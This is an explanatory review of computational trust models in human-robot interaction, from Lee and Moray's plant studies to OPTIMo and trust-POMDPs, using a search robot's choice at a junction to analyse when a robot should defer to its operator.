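# Models of trust in human-robot interaction and their limits in deciding when a robot should rely on a human

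## The decision a robot faces and the terms used to describe trust

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together, and trust has been one of its central topics for about twenty years. In that time, researchers have built many trust models, which are theories, formulas or programs that describe or estimate how far one party will, or should, rely on another. Some describe how a person comes to use a machine or to leave it switched off. Others run on the robot and produce a trust score, a number (often between 0 and 1) for how far a person trusts the robot or how far the robot can rely on the person. Most of the models date from before 2025. Disagreement is the hard case for all of them, because a robot can act on only one of two conflicting judgements.

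A search robot in a damaged building might reach a junction with a survivor somewhere down one of two passages. Its operator, the person commanding it from outside, tells it to go right, but its own map indicates left. The robot can defer, which means following the operator against its own judgement, or it can override the operator and turn left. Either could be wrong. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, recall that the people who drove search robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep, had dust in the camera picture, and made mistakes. The robot also had trouble in their own experiment in a university building, where shiny surfaces deflected the laser beams it used to navigate, and a box missing from its map narrowed a doorway so much that it slowed to a crawl or got stuck.

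### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee. The usual definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee's actions, in the expectation that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee.

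Mayer and colleagues based trust on three qualities of the trustee. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Any one can be missing when the other two are present. For example, a competent and honest manager with no attachment to a junior employee may still use what the employee confides to help the company at the employee's expense. At the junction, ability matters most, at least while nobody has a reason to send the robot the wrong way. Ability does not carry over from task to task, which is why Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify "to do what?" An operator who is quick to spot a survivor on camera may have a poor memory for floor plans. Trustors also differ in their general propensity to trust, which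 governs how they treat a stranger before they have any evidence. For a robot, the counterpart is its initial score for a new operator.

Being willing to take a risk does not expose a person to harm until they act on it. In the 1995 model, the trustor compares trust with perceived risk and acts only if trust is greater. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automatic machinery, also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Reliance here means letting another party's judgement or action decide the outcome. People can trust a machine but not use it because switching it on would take too long. They can also cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm. A record of who followed whom is therefore weak evidence about trust.

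Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual reliability, and calibration is how closely the trustor's trust matches it. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Both cases concern people's trust in machines, but a robot's trust score for its operator can be badly calibrated in the same way. Trust can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated at a given moment. Lee and See call trust temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the trustee can do. A score averaged over a whole shift will not show that the operator became less reliable in the last hour because of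 exhaustion.

Self-confidence is the trustor's estimate of its own ability to do the task. Studies of people at control panels have often compared it with their trust in the machine. For the robot at the junction, self-confidence is the reliability it assigns to its own map.

Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found no widely accepted definition of trust in research on people or on automation. In a stronger objection from sociology, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* that interactions between a person and a robot lack the conditions that make trust between people possible. They say that the commitment is not mutual, that neither side submits to the other's judgement or can make claims about how the other ought to behave, and that a robot can disappoint someone by breaking down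 but cannot betray anyone. To separate reliance from trust, they borrow a test from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg: someone who relies on a person remains the judge of that person's actions, while someone who trusts a person lets that person be the judge.

They are writing about human trust in robots, but their test applies with at least as much force to a robot's trust in a human. A human can betray trust, so that condition is met. But a program that computes a score for its operator and compares it with a threshold makes the final judgement itself, so on Hertzberg's account it relies on the operator without trusting them. Engineers still call the score trust, and the robot faces the same choice at the junction whichever term is used.

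### Natural and artificial trust

The term "trust score" is used for two different numbers. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, a systematic review of models for robots and other artificial agents, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by who does the trusting. Natural trust is a person's trust in the robot, which the robot estimates. Artificial trust is the robot's estimate of how far it can rely on a human or another robot. They illustrate artificial trust with a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot offers to carry the dishes and suggests that the person handle the cutlery.

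One score can be high when the other is low. An operator who fully trusts the robot may misremember the building, while one who distrusts it may know every corridor. The robot can use a high natural-trust score to predict that the operator will probably leave the controls alone, but not to determine whether the survivor is on the right.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that each search robot in an emergency team keep two separate models of trust, because each depends on different evidence. "Trust-in" is the trust that others place in the robot, and "trust-out" is the trust it places in them. If a teammate delegates fewer tasks to the robot and takes manual control more often, trust-in should fall. If a teammate breaks an applicable regulation, trust-out should fall, and the robot might monitor that teammate more closely.

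For a long time, researchers paid far more attention to humans' trust in robots than to robots' trust in humans. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that this leaves the robot with either unconditional trust in its human partner or none. Unconditional trust can harm performance and safety. Without trust, the robot has to verify every human action, which slows the work. Neither approach addresses when the robot should follow a particular operator.

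### What the decision requires

To decide at the junction whether to rely on the operator, the robot needs to know how reliable it and the operator each are on the question at hand, whether their errors are independent, how serious each possible error would be, and who has the authority to decide.

Suppose exactly one of two passages leads to the survivor, and both were equally likely before anyone looked. The operator picks the correct passage 60% of the time and the robot 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the operator is correct and the robot is wrong is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The probability that the robot is correct and the operator is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. They therefore disagree with probability 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46, and when they do, the operator is correct with probability 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39.

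If both errors are equally bad, the robot should go left. But suppose the floor on the left is unsound. Wrongly going left then has a loss of 10, because the robot may fall through, while wrongly going right has a loss of 1, for a few wasted minutes. The expected loss is about 3.9 (0.39 × 10) for going left and about 0.6 (0.61 × 1) for going right, so the robot should follow the operator and go right, even though the operator is less accurate than the robot.

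This is elementary decision theory, and the report uses it below to test each trust model by asking how many of the five inputs the model supplies and which way a robot using it would turn. It also quantifies the comparison of trust with risk in Mayer and colleagues. With these costs, the operator's route is better whenever the operator's chance of being correct exceeds 1/(1 + 10), about 0.09. A trust score of 0.39 is high enough here but too low when the costs are equal, so no fixed threshold on the score can be correct in both cases.

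The operator's word doesn't change the decision in this example, because a mistake on the left loses ten times as much as a mistake on the right. Had the operator stayed silent, the map alone would have given the right-hand passage a 30% chance, for expected losses of 3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, and the robot should still have gone right. The operator's word changes the decision only when the ratio of the two losses is in a middle range. For instance, if a mistake on the left loses 2 and a mistake on the right loses 1, the robot would go left on its map alone and right after hearing the operator.

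In that middle range the assumption of independent errors matters a lot, and the best recent measurements suggest it is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 written questions, on tasks such as checking facts or spotting unsafe plans. Committees of three people scored 62.5% and the model Sonnet 65.3%, close to the accuracies of the operator and robot at the junction. Only the people were correct on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. If their errors had been independent, those shares would have been about 22% and 24%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relation. Results from written questions may not carry over to corridors, but if the same correlation held at the junction, the operator's chance of being correct in a disagreement would drop from 0.39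 to 0.32. With costs of 2 and 1, the robot would then go left again.

| Cost of error (left, right) | Evidence | Chance that the right-hand passage is correct | Expected loss going left | Expected loss going right | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | map alone | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.7 | right |
| 10, 1 | map and operator, independent errors | 0.39 | 3.9 | 0.6 | right |
| 1, 1 | map and operator, independent errors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 | left |
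| 2, 1 | map alone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | left |
| 2, 1 | map and operator, independent errors | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.61 | right |
| 2, 1 | map and operator, errors correlated at 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.68 | left |

A robot and a human tend to make errors together partly because they look at the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse a person who receives an AI's recommendation and wants to minimise expected loss. A physician, for example, may count a test result twice by adding it to a recommendation that already took it into account. Amin and colleagues prove that someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent can do worse with an informative recommendation than without it, but that this never happens to someone who accounts for the overlap correctly.

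A robot faces the same problem with the roles reversed. In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, the operator's screen showed the robot's map, laser readings and planned path. An operator who agrees with the robot after looking at that screen has added little, while one who disagrees may know something the map leaves out or may have misread the screen. An operator whose errors were negatively correlated with the robot's would be more helpful. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when human and AI errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can construct strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

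The robot needs to know reliability "on this question", at this junction, which is harder to estimate than averages like the 60% and 70%. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a perfect chooser between the people's answer and Sonnet's would have scored 78.0%, well above either alone. The researchers then tested rules that chose between the two on each question based on how confident each side was, in 260 configurations. Even the rule that did best on the test questions in each configuration scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points lower than always using the better of the two sources.

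An estimate of reliability cannot settle who should have authority over control. Chiou and colleagues had twelve volunteers drive a real robot through a search of several offices. In one condition, either the volunteer or the control software could switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation. When some volunteers left the planned path to get a better look at a hazard sign, the software registered a drop in performance and took over, and the volunteers took the controls back. The mode changed about 15 times per run, compared with 9 when only the human could switch, though the software made only 3 or 4 of those changes. Runs in which the software took over more often lasted longer. The researchers suggested that either the struggle for control slowed the runs or weaker drivers needed more help.

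Webb and Hunt would have the team agree before the mission on who decides what and under what conditions control changes hands. A slow rover mapping an empty building might run with full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand control back to a person. If the robot had to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian get out, it should pass the decision to a human teammate, because in their view such value judgements are a human responsibility. The costs of 10 and 1 at the junction are a judgement of that kind, since somebody has to decide how many wasted minutes of a survivor's time equal one lost robot. A robot can't learn this by measuring its operator's accuracy, however long it does so.

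## How people decide between automation and themselves

Many trust models in robotics derive from studies of people who supervise industrial plants. An operator can leave the plant's automatic controllers running or take over by hand. This is the reverse of the robot's choice at the junction, where a machine decides whether to rely on a person. Starting in the late 1980s, researchers asked operators how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own control, then compared the answers with what the operators did.

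### Muir's account of trust in machines

Lewis and colleagues summarise Muir's account of trust in machines, which combines two theories of trust between people. Barber's theory supplied three expectations: persistence (things will go on working as they have), technical competence (the partner can do the job) and fiduciary responsibility (the partner will put its duty to others before its own interests). The other theory holds that people first trust a partner whose behaviour they can predict, then one they regard as dependable, and finally develop faith, which extends to situations they have not yet seen.

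Trust in machines may not grow from predictability to dependability to faith. Muir and Moray expected that order when they tested it in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, but their results suggested the reverse, as *Revisiting Trust in Machines* recounts. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so the order is still in dispute. If faith does come first, operators decide how much to rely on a machine before they have much evidence about it.

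Muir and Moray also found that when one function of the plant failed, operators came to distrust other functions in the same subsystem but not independent subsystems, even similar ones. Faults that varied in size reduced trust more than large constant faults, perhaps because an operator can learn to correct for a constant error.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, with two pumps and a heater that participants could each set to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, Lee and Moray introduced faults that stopped a pump from responding accurately. Trust rose slightly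 while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

Trust depended on more than the pump's current state, though. According to Lewis and colleagues, when faults continued from trial to trial, trust took six trials to reach its lowest point, then recovered gradually while the faults went on. Small faults had almost no effect on trust.

Lee and Moray described these ratings with a time-series equation, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. With general symbols for the weights, and a memory of one trial, it has this form:

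T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a₁·P(t) + a₂·P(t−1) + b₁·F(t) + b₂·F(t−1) + e(t)

- T(t) is trust after trial t, and φ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over.
- P is the plant's performance (how much it produced), on the current trial and the one before.
- F is the size of any fault, again on both trials. Faults lower trust even when production holds up.
- e(t) is random variation.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, report that a carry-over of 0.5 fitted ratings from this kind of task well. Considering only that term, a fault that lowers an operator's trust by 4 points leaves it 2 points lower on the next trial and 1 point lower on the one after, even if the pump works perfectly again.

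This equation predicts trust but not what operators do. In 1994 Lee and Moray extended it, having found that the use of automatic control correlated strongly with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the result:

Auto(t) = φ·Auto(t−1) + A₁·[T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂·Bias + a(t)

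- Auto(t) is the percentage of automatic control the operator uses, and φ now measures habit, or how far present use depends on past use.
- T(t) − SC(t) is trust in the controller minus self-confidence in manual control, with weight A₁.
- Bias is the individual operator's standing inclination towards manual operation, with weight A₂.
- a(t) is random variation.

The work is known for the rule in the middle term, that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take over when they don't. How well the model predicts behaviour also depends on the other terms. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments on the plant. In the second, a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three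 controllers. These figures are high partly because the bias term includes information about each person that the two ratings leave out. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults and found that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. A robot that had only the two ratings for a new operator would predict that operator's behaviour less well.

### Preference that builds up over time

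Lee and Moray's equation describes a whole trial at once. Gao and Lee instead modeled the deliberation itself, using decision field theory, a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes, and each moment of attention slightly increases the preference for one option or the other. The person acts once that preference crosses a threshold.

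Gao and Lee apply this to an operator who has to choose again and again. Each round has four steps:

1. The operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is, and another about their own manual control. A clear display moves the belief most of the way towards the truth, and a poor one moves it only slightly.
2. Trust moves towards the belief about the automation: T(n) = (1 − s)·T(n−1) + s·B(n) + noise, where B is the belief and s sets the speed. Self-confidence follows the same formula with the belief about manual control.
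3. Preference for automation is the difference, P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).
4. An operator who is using automation switches to manual only when P falls below −θ, and switches back only when P rises above θ. In between, they carry on as before.

Because of the threshold θ, an operator can stay in manual control when the automation is more capable, which would not happen under a plain comparison. Suppose the display is clear, there is no noise, and the model uses Gao and Lee's settings of s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and an initial preference of 0.3 for automation. A fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.4 while the operator's stays at 0.9, a difference of −0.5. After one round, preference is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.10, and the operator leaves the automation on. After two rounds it is −0.30, which is below −0.27, and the operator takes over. The fault is then repaired, and the automation's capability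 returns to 1.0, slightly better than the operator's. Preference rises to −0.10, then 0, then 0.05, and levels off at 0.1. It never reaches 0.27, so the operator stays in manual control until a random fluctuation pushes preference above that value.

The choice also depends on whether the operator can see how the automation performs while not using it. An air traffic controller can watch the radar's performance even while ignoring it, but an operator has to use a photocopier's sorter to find out whether it works. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator's belief about a machine like the sorter drifts back towards its initial value whenever the machine is off.

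Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. Half of them heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. People spent nearly all or nearly none of a trial in automatic control, and in the condition that Gao and Lee examined in detail, removing the threshold cut the fit from 79% to 6%. Removing inertia, so that trust jumped at once to the operator's current belief, cut it only to 77%. Gao and Lee chose several settings by searching for a good fit to these same data, so the percentages measure how well the model can describe these operators and are weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

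### What trust rests on

In all of these equations, trust depends mainly on how well the machine has been working. Lee and See give trust three sources: performance (what the automation achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person. Process could matter a good deal when a robot is judging an operator. An operator who sees a hand move on the camera and one who is guessing may both tell the robot to go right, and the robot can't tell them apart from a record of past accuracy. However, there is little evidence for sources of trust other than performance. Lewis and colleagues note that it consists mostly of correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

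Hoff and Bashir's model, as Williams and colleagues describe it, divides trust into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust belongs to the person and stays fairly constant over time. Situational trust depends on the environment, and learned trust depends on what the person already knows about the system and on how it performs. Dispositional trust is easy to detect in recent data. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people about their general propensity to trust automation before they saw an AI system answer anything. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with an initial estimate of the system's accuracy that was about 8 percentage points higher. Two people can therefore begin with very different trust in the same machine before either has seen how it performs.

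Biswas and colleagues also note that meta-analyses and reviews consistently find perceived reliability to be among the main causes of trust and reliance. The distinction between perceived and actual reliability matters because the two diverge in the studies below.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Attempts to reproduce the rule have had mixed results. In one set of experiments that Lewis and colleagues describe, the difference between trust and self-confidence was the only predictor of reliance on an automatic controller, but later work with a higher level of automation did not reproduce Lee and Moray's finding. Williams and colleagues cite a signal-detection task in which people relied on the system even though they trusted it less than themselves. They also cite a study suggesting that operators high in both trust and self-confidence prefer more automation. Subtracting self-confidence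 from trust cannot account for that preference, because it gives the same result for operators who are low in both. The model that Williams and colleagues built on data from 340 people keeps the two ratings separate and lets each influence the other. It also departs from the rule for some combinations of trust and self-confidence.

In studies that Lewis and colleagues discuss, a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not change whether they followed its advice. A trust questionnaire would therefore have wrongly predicted a change in behaviour.

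Lee and Moray's rule, that people choose between automation and themselves based on the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence, was still a standard hypothesis by 2026. Biswas and colleagues tested it on 7,200 decisions by 240 participants, who worked through three tasks with a simulated AI assistant that was correct 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Before each answer, participants chose whether to respond themselves or let the AI respond. When the analysis included both beliefs, a 10-point rise in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If people acted on the difference alone, the two effects would be equal and opposite in log-odds. The estimates were 1.92 and −1.54, with standard errors of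 0.32 and 0.34, so the data are compatible with the rule, although Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI has the stronger influence.

In that study, people said what they thought of the AI's next answer and then made a decision about it. General statements about trust predict such decisions less well. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a model of staff turnover with an AI agent. Beforehand, the participants rated how involved they stay when they work with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated how involved they had been. The two ratings did not align. The 12 novices were on average about one point less involved than they had stated, while the 8 experts were close to their estimates. Participants who trusted AI more ended the session more confident in the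 output (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. The sample is small, and the advance ratings concerned people's usual work, so some of the gap may reflect an unfamiliar task.

One of the novices, a designer, trusted AI less than anyone else in the group but delegated anyway because she did not know how to do the work herself. This is consistent with Lee and Moray's rule, because her self-confidence was probably even lower than her trust. A robot that measured only her trust would have wrongly predicted that she would take over.

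### The mistakes the rule contains

Lee and Moray's rule describes what operators do, but whether they should do it depends on how accurate the two ratings are. People adjust such ratings in ways that engineers would not choose.

Yang and colleagues measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each recommendation. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then took 40 tests in which they had to pick the picture they had seen over a distractor. In each test, they answered from memory, received a recommendation from an aid that was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid. Wrong recommendations reduced trust more than correct ones raised it. They reduced it more when the participant's final answer was also wrong than when the participant overruled the aid and answered correctly. Correct recommendations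 raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong.

Biswas and colleagues found that people also learn too slowly. They compared participants' changes in belief with Bayes' rule, which says the estimate of the AI's accuracy should change by (outcome − current estimate)/(n₀ + t). The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held their initial view. Someone who starts at 50% with n₀ = 4 and sees one wrong answer should lower their estimate by 0.5/5, or 10 points. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. A 10-point higher estimate at the end of one task went with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another, even though the AI's accuracy on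 the two was unrelated. Muir and Moray saw less carryover between the subsystems of their plant, perhaps because people see an assistant with a single interface as a single thing.

A robot that copied these habits would penalise an operator too heavily for bad outcomes that were not the operator's fault, and would be slow to notice when the operator was tiring. It can instead use the Bayesian formula, which takes one line of code and works just as well for a human trustee, provided the robot finds out whether the human was right.

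### Turning the comparison around

Some drone control systems switch between manual and autonomous flight by comparing the operator's trust in the automation with the operator's self-confidence. Suppose the robot at the junction applies the rule in reverse, deferring when its trust in the operator exceeds its confidence in its own map and overriding otherwise. It can only compare the two numbers if they have the same unit. Lee and Moray's operators rated both trust and self-confidence themselves, whereas a robot's confidence in its map comes from laser readings and its score for the operator comes from a history of instructions. The natural common unit is the chance of being right about the passage, which was 0.6 for the operator and 0.7 for the robot, so the robot overrides the operator and turns left.

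When the robot and the operator disagree and both errors are equally bad, the correct decision is to trust whichever is more accurate, however strongly their errors correlate. This holds as long as the passages start out equally likely and each party is equally accurate about both. The chance that only the operator is right equals the operator's accuracy minus the chance that both are right, and the chance that only the robot is right equals the robot's accuracy minus the same quantity. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared term and leaves the difference in accuracy, 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the robot is more likely to be right. The robot therefore doesn't need to estimate independence, which is the hardest of the five inputs to obtain.

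The reversed rule fails when costs are unequal, because it doesn't take them into account. For example, it sends the robot left even when the floor there is unsound. The rule supplies only two of the five inputs, the reliability of each party, and leaves out costs and who has the authority to decide. Adding costs turns it back into the expected-loss calculation.

Gao and Lee's version behaves worse when reversed. The difference of −0.1 is smaller in size than the threshold of 0.27, so the robot would keep whatever arrangement was already in force. Given the same evidence, it would go right if it had been following the operator and left if it had been steering itself. This reluctance to switch may fairly describe human operators. In a robot, it could help prevent the constant changes of control that Chiou and colleagues saw in their search experiment, but a designer should then set the threshold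 by how much switching hurts performance, not by how reluctant plant operators were to give up manual control.

The photocopier problem also applies to the robot, because each time it overrides the operator it loses the chance to see where the operator's route would have led. If only one of two passages at a junction is correct, and the robot goes left against the operator's advice and finds the passage empty, it knows the advice was correct. Few instructions can be checked this way. If the operator says "slow down" and the robot doesn't, it learns very little from a safe arrival about whether the warning was sound. A robot with low initial trust could keep overriding a good operator for a long time without collecting the evidence that would correct it.

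### Whether a robot's score is trust at all

Wacquez and colleagues argue that trust requires mutual commitment, so the trustor should also suspend judgement, avoid constant interference and give up excessive monitoring. A search robot that accepted those duties would stop checking the directions an exhausted operator gave it. In Lee's fourth experiment, plant operators kept judging their automatic controllers and watched the ones they distrusted more often than the rest, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

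Wacquez and colleagues quote a reply from robotics research that trust can be one-way, so a person can trust a robot whether or not it trusts them back. This allows for human trust in robots but not for a robot's trust in its operator, since the quoted passage describes it as "currently not possible" for a robot to reciprocate trust.

Artificial trust needs a different defence, one based on its function. The expected-loss calculation does not require the robot to feel vulnerable, owe the operator anything or be capable of betrayal. The plan is only as good as the estimate of the operator's accuracy, and a richer concept of trust will not correct a wrong estimate.

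The defence covers planning, but not how an operator might react to being scored. The experiments that found the difference rule with an automatic controller also tested human partners. Lewis and colleagues report that participants were more likely to hand a task to a human partner who they thought had a low opinion of their trustworthiness, and tended to keep control when they believed the partner thought well of them. The effect disappeared when the partner was an automatic controller. A robot that shows its operator a trust score falls somewhere between those two partners. If operators react to the robot as participants did to human partners, a low score could lead them to give up decisions that they were better placed to make.

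## Robots that estimate how much a person trusts them

Lee and Moray asked their plant operators to rate their trust after every trial. A working robot can't keep stopping to give people a questionnaire, so researchers have written programs that estimate natural trust, a person's trust in the robot, from what the person does. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, criticize most earlier research for taking a "snapshot" of trust, typically with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, although trust can grow and decay throughout. The newer programs update the trust score during the work, and some use it to plan the robot's next action.

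### Estimating trust every few seconds

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced the best-known early program, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), in 2015. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full. In this work, a person supervises a simulated drone that uses its camera to follow a boundary, such as a coastline or a highway, and can take over the steering with a gamepad at any time.

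OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of probability rules that connect something hidden (here, trust) to things the robot can observe, repeated at every time step. It divides the session into short windows, usually of three seconds, and takes up to five inputs from each:

- P, the drone's performance from 0 to 1, which depends on how often its tracking software fails to produce a steering command.
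- I, whether the supervisor took over the steering.
- E, whether the supervisor had a reason to take over that has nothing to do with trust, such as moving the drone to a new boundary.
- C, an optional button press for "trust gained", "trust lost" or "trust unchanged".
- F, an optional trust rating from 0 to 1, which participants gave at the end of each session.

The output is a probability for each of 300 narrow ranges of trust between 0 and 1. At first they are all equally likely, because participants found it hard to rate a robot they had never worked with. In each window, OPTIMo first predicts how the drone's performance will have moved trust, then compares the prediction with what the supervisor did. The prediction follows this equation:

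T(k) = T(k−1) + b + w·P(k) + d·[P(k) − P(k−1)] + noise

T(k) is trust in window k, and b, w and d are weights the program learns separately for each person. For one participant, they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. Each window of good performance therefore raised expected trust by 0.0064, the first window of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further window of failure lowered it by 0.0089. A 15-second failure lowered expected trust by about 0.047, and the drone needed about 21 seconds of good flying to restore it.

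The comparison step uses a second equation, for the chance that the supervisor takes over. For the same participant it was:

chance of taking over = S(131.2 − 157.1·T(k) − 9887·[T(k) − T(k−1)] + 83.84·E(k))

The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The probability that this participant would take over is 99.6% at a steady trust of 0.80, and about 9% at 0.85. If the supervisor leaves the controls alone for three seconds, OPTIMo can therefore almost rule out a trust of 0.80. When the supervisor is switching boundaries, the probability of taking over is close to 1 at any level of trust, so a takeover then is almost no evidence of how much the supervisor trusts the robot. OPTIMo treats button presses and ratings in the same way, allowing for accidental presses. It multiplies the probability of each level of trust by the probability of the observed behaviour at that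 level, rescales the results to add up to 1, and moves on to the next window.

Xu trained a separate copy of the model on each of 21 participants' first five sessions and tested it on their last five. In 72% of the later windows, the copy described above correctly predicted whether its participant would take over, which is useful but far below the near-certainties in its equation. Xu mainly compared the model with rivals, including Lee and Moray's time-series equation, on how well each predicted the ratings participants gave after a session.

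| Model | Data used to fit it | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, one estimate per session | each person separately | 0.12 |
| Lee and Moray's equation | all participants, with an outside measure of performance | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo, one estimate every 3 seconds | each person separately | 0.16 |
| Xu's earlier regression | all participants | 0.19 |
| Lee and Moray's equation | each person separately, from the robot's own data | 0.32 |
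| Xu's earlier regression | each person separately, from the robot's own data | 0.76 |

OPTIMo far outperforms the older equation when both have only the information a working drone would have, but the gap nearly disappears when the older equation can use every participant's data and an outside measure of how often the boundary left the camera's view. The more important advance is that OPTIMo updates every three seconds without asking for a rating each time. Its estimates correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, though a real correlation is easy to miss with five test ratings per person.

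In these sessions, how often supervisors took over from the drone was strongly related to the trust they reported, while the drone's count of its failures was only weakly related to it. When Xu repeated the same flights, people took over about as often as before but gave different trust ratings.

Xu then had robots act on the estimate. If it fell by more than a threshold set for that person within about 15 seconds, the robot slowed to 80% or 60% of its normal speed and smoothed its steering. This was meant to limit the damage from bad steering and to look like hesitation, so that the supervisor would step in. Xu reports that this behavior made teams more efficient in a simulator and in field trials.

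### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang use a much simpler model. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. α counts good experiences with the robot, and β counts bad ones. The trust score is the average of the distribution, α/(α + β).

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) gives an example in which a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more. Suppose a person starts with α = 100 and β = 50, a score of 100/150, or 0.67. A success raises the score to 110/160, or 0.69. A failure instead would lower it to 100/170, or 0.59, and the robot would then need four successes in a row to get back to 0.67. The score changes less as the counts grow. If the person had started with α = 1,000 and β = 500, the same failure would have lowered the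 score by less than 0.01.

With these settings, the score converges to a value below the robot's actual reliability. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time adds an average of 9 to α and 2 to β per task, so the score approaches 9/11, or 0.82. At 70% reliability it approaches 0.54. These settings are for a simulation, and a real person's would differ. But whenever failures count for more than successes, the model predicts that people will end up trusting an imperfect robot less than its record justifies. Letting people watch the robot for longer would therefore not be enough to calibrate their trust.

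### Planning around a person's trust

OPTIMo and the Beta model estimate trust, but other software must decide how the robot should act on the estimate. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) combine estimation and decision-making in one model, the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method for planning when part of the situation must be inferred.

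In the task, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can either let the robot take it or intervene and pick it up.

The state consists of the objects still on the table and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can see the objects but not the trust, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven levels.

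The second part describes how trust changes after each step. The new level is m·T + c plus random variation, where T is the old level and m and c depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. Chen and colleagues estimated m and c from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust, failures lowered it, and interventions left it the same or slightly lower. Failures lowered trust most when it was high.

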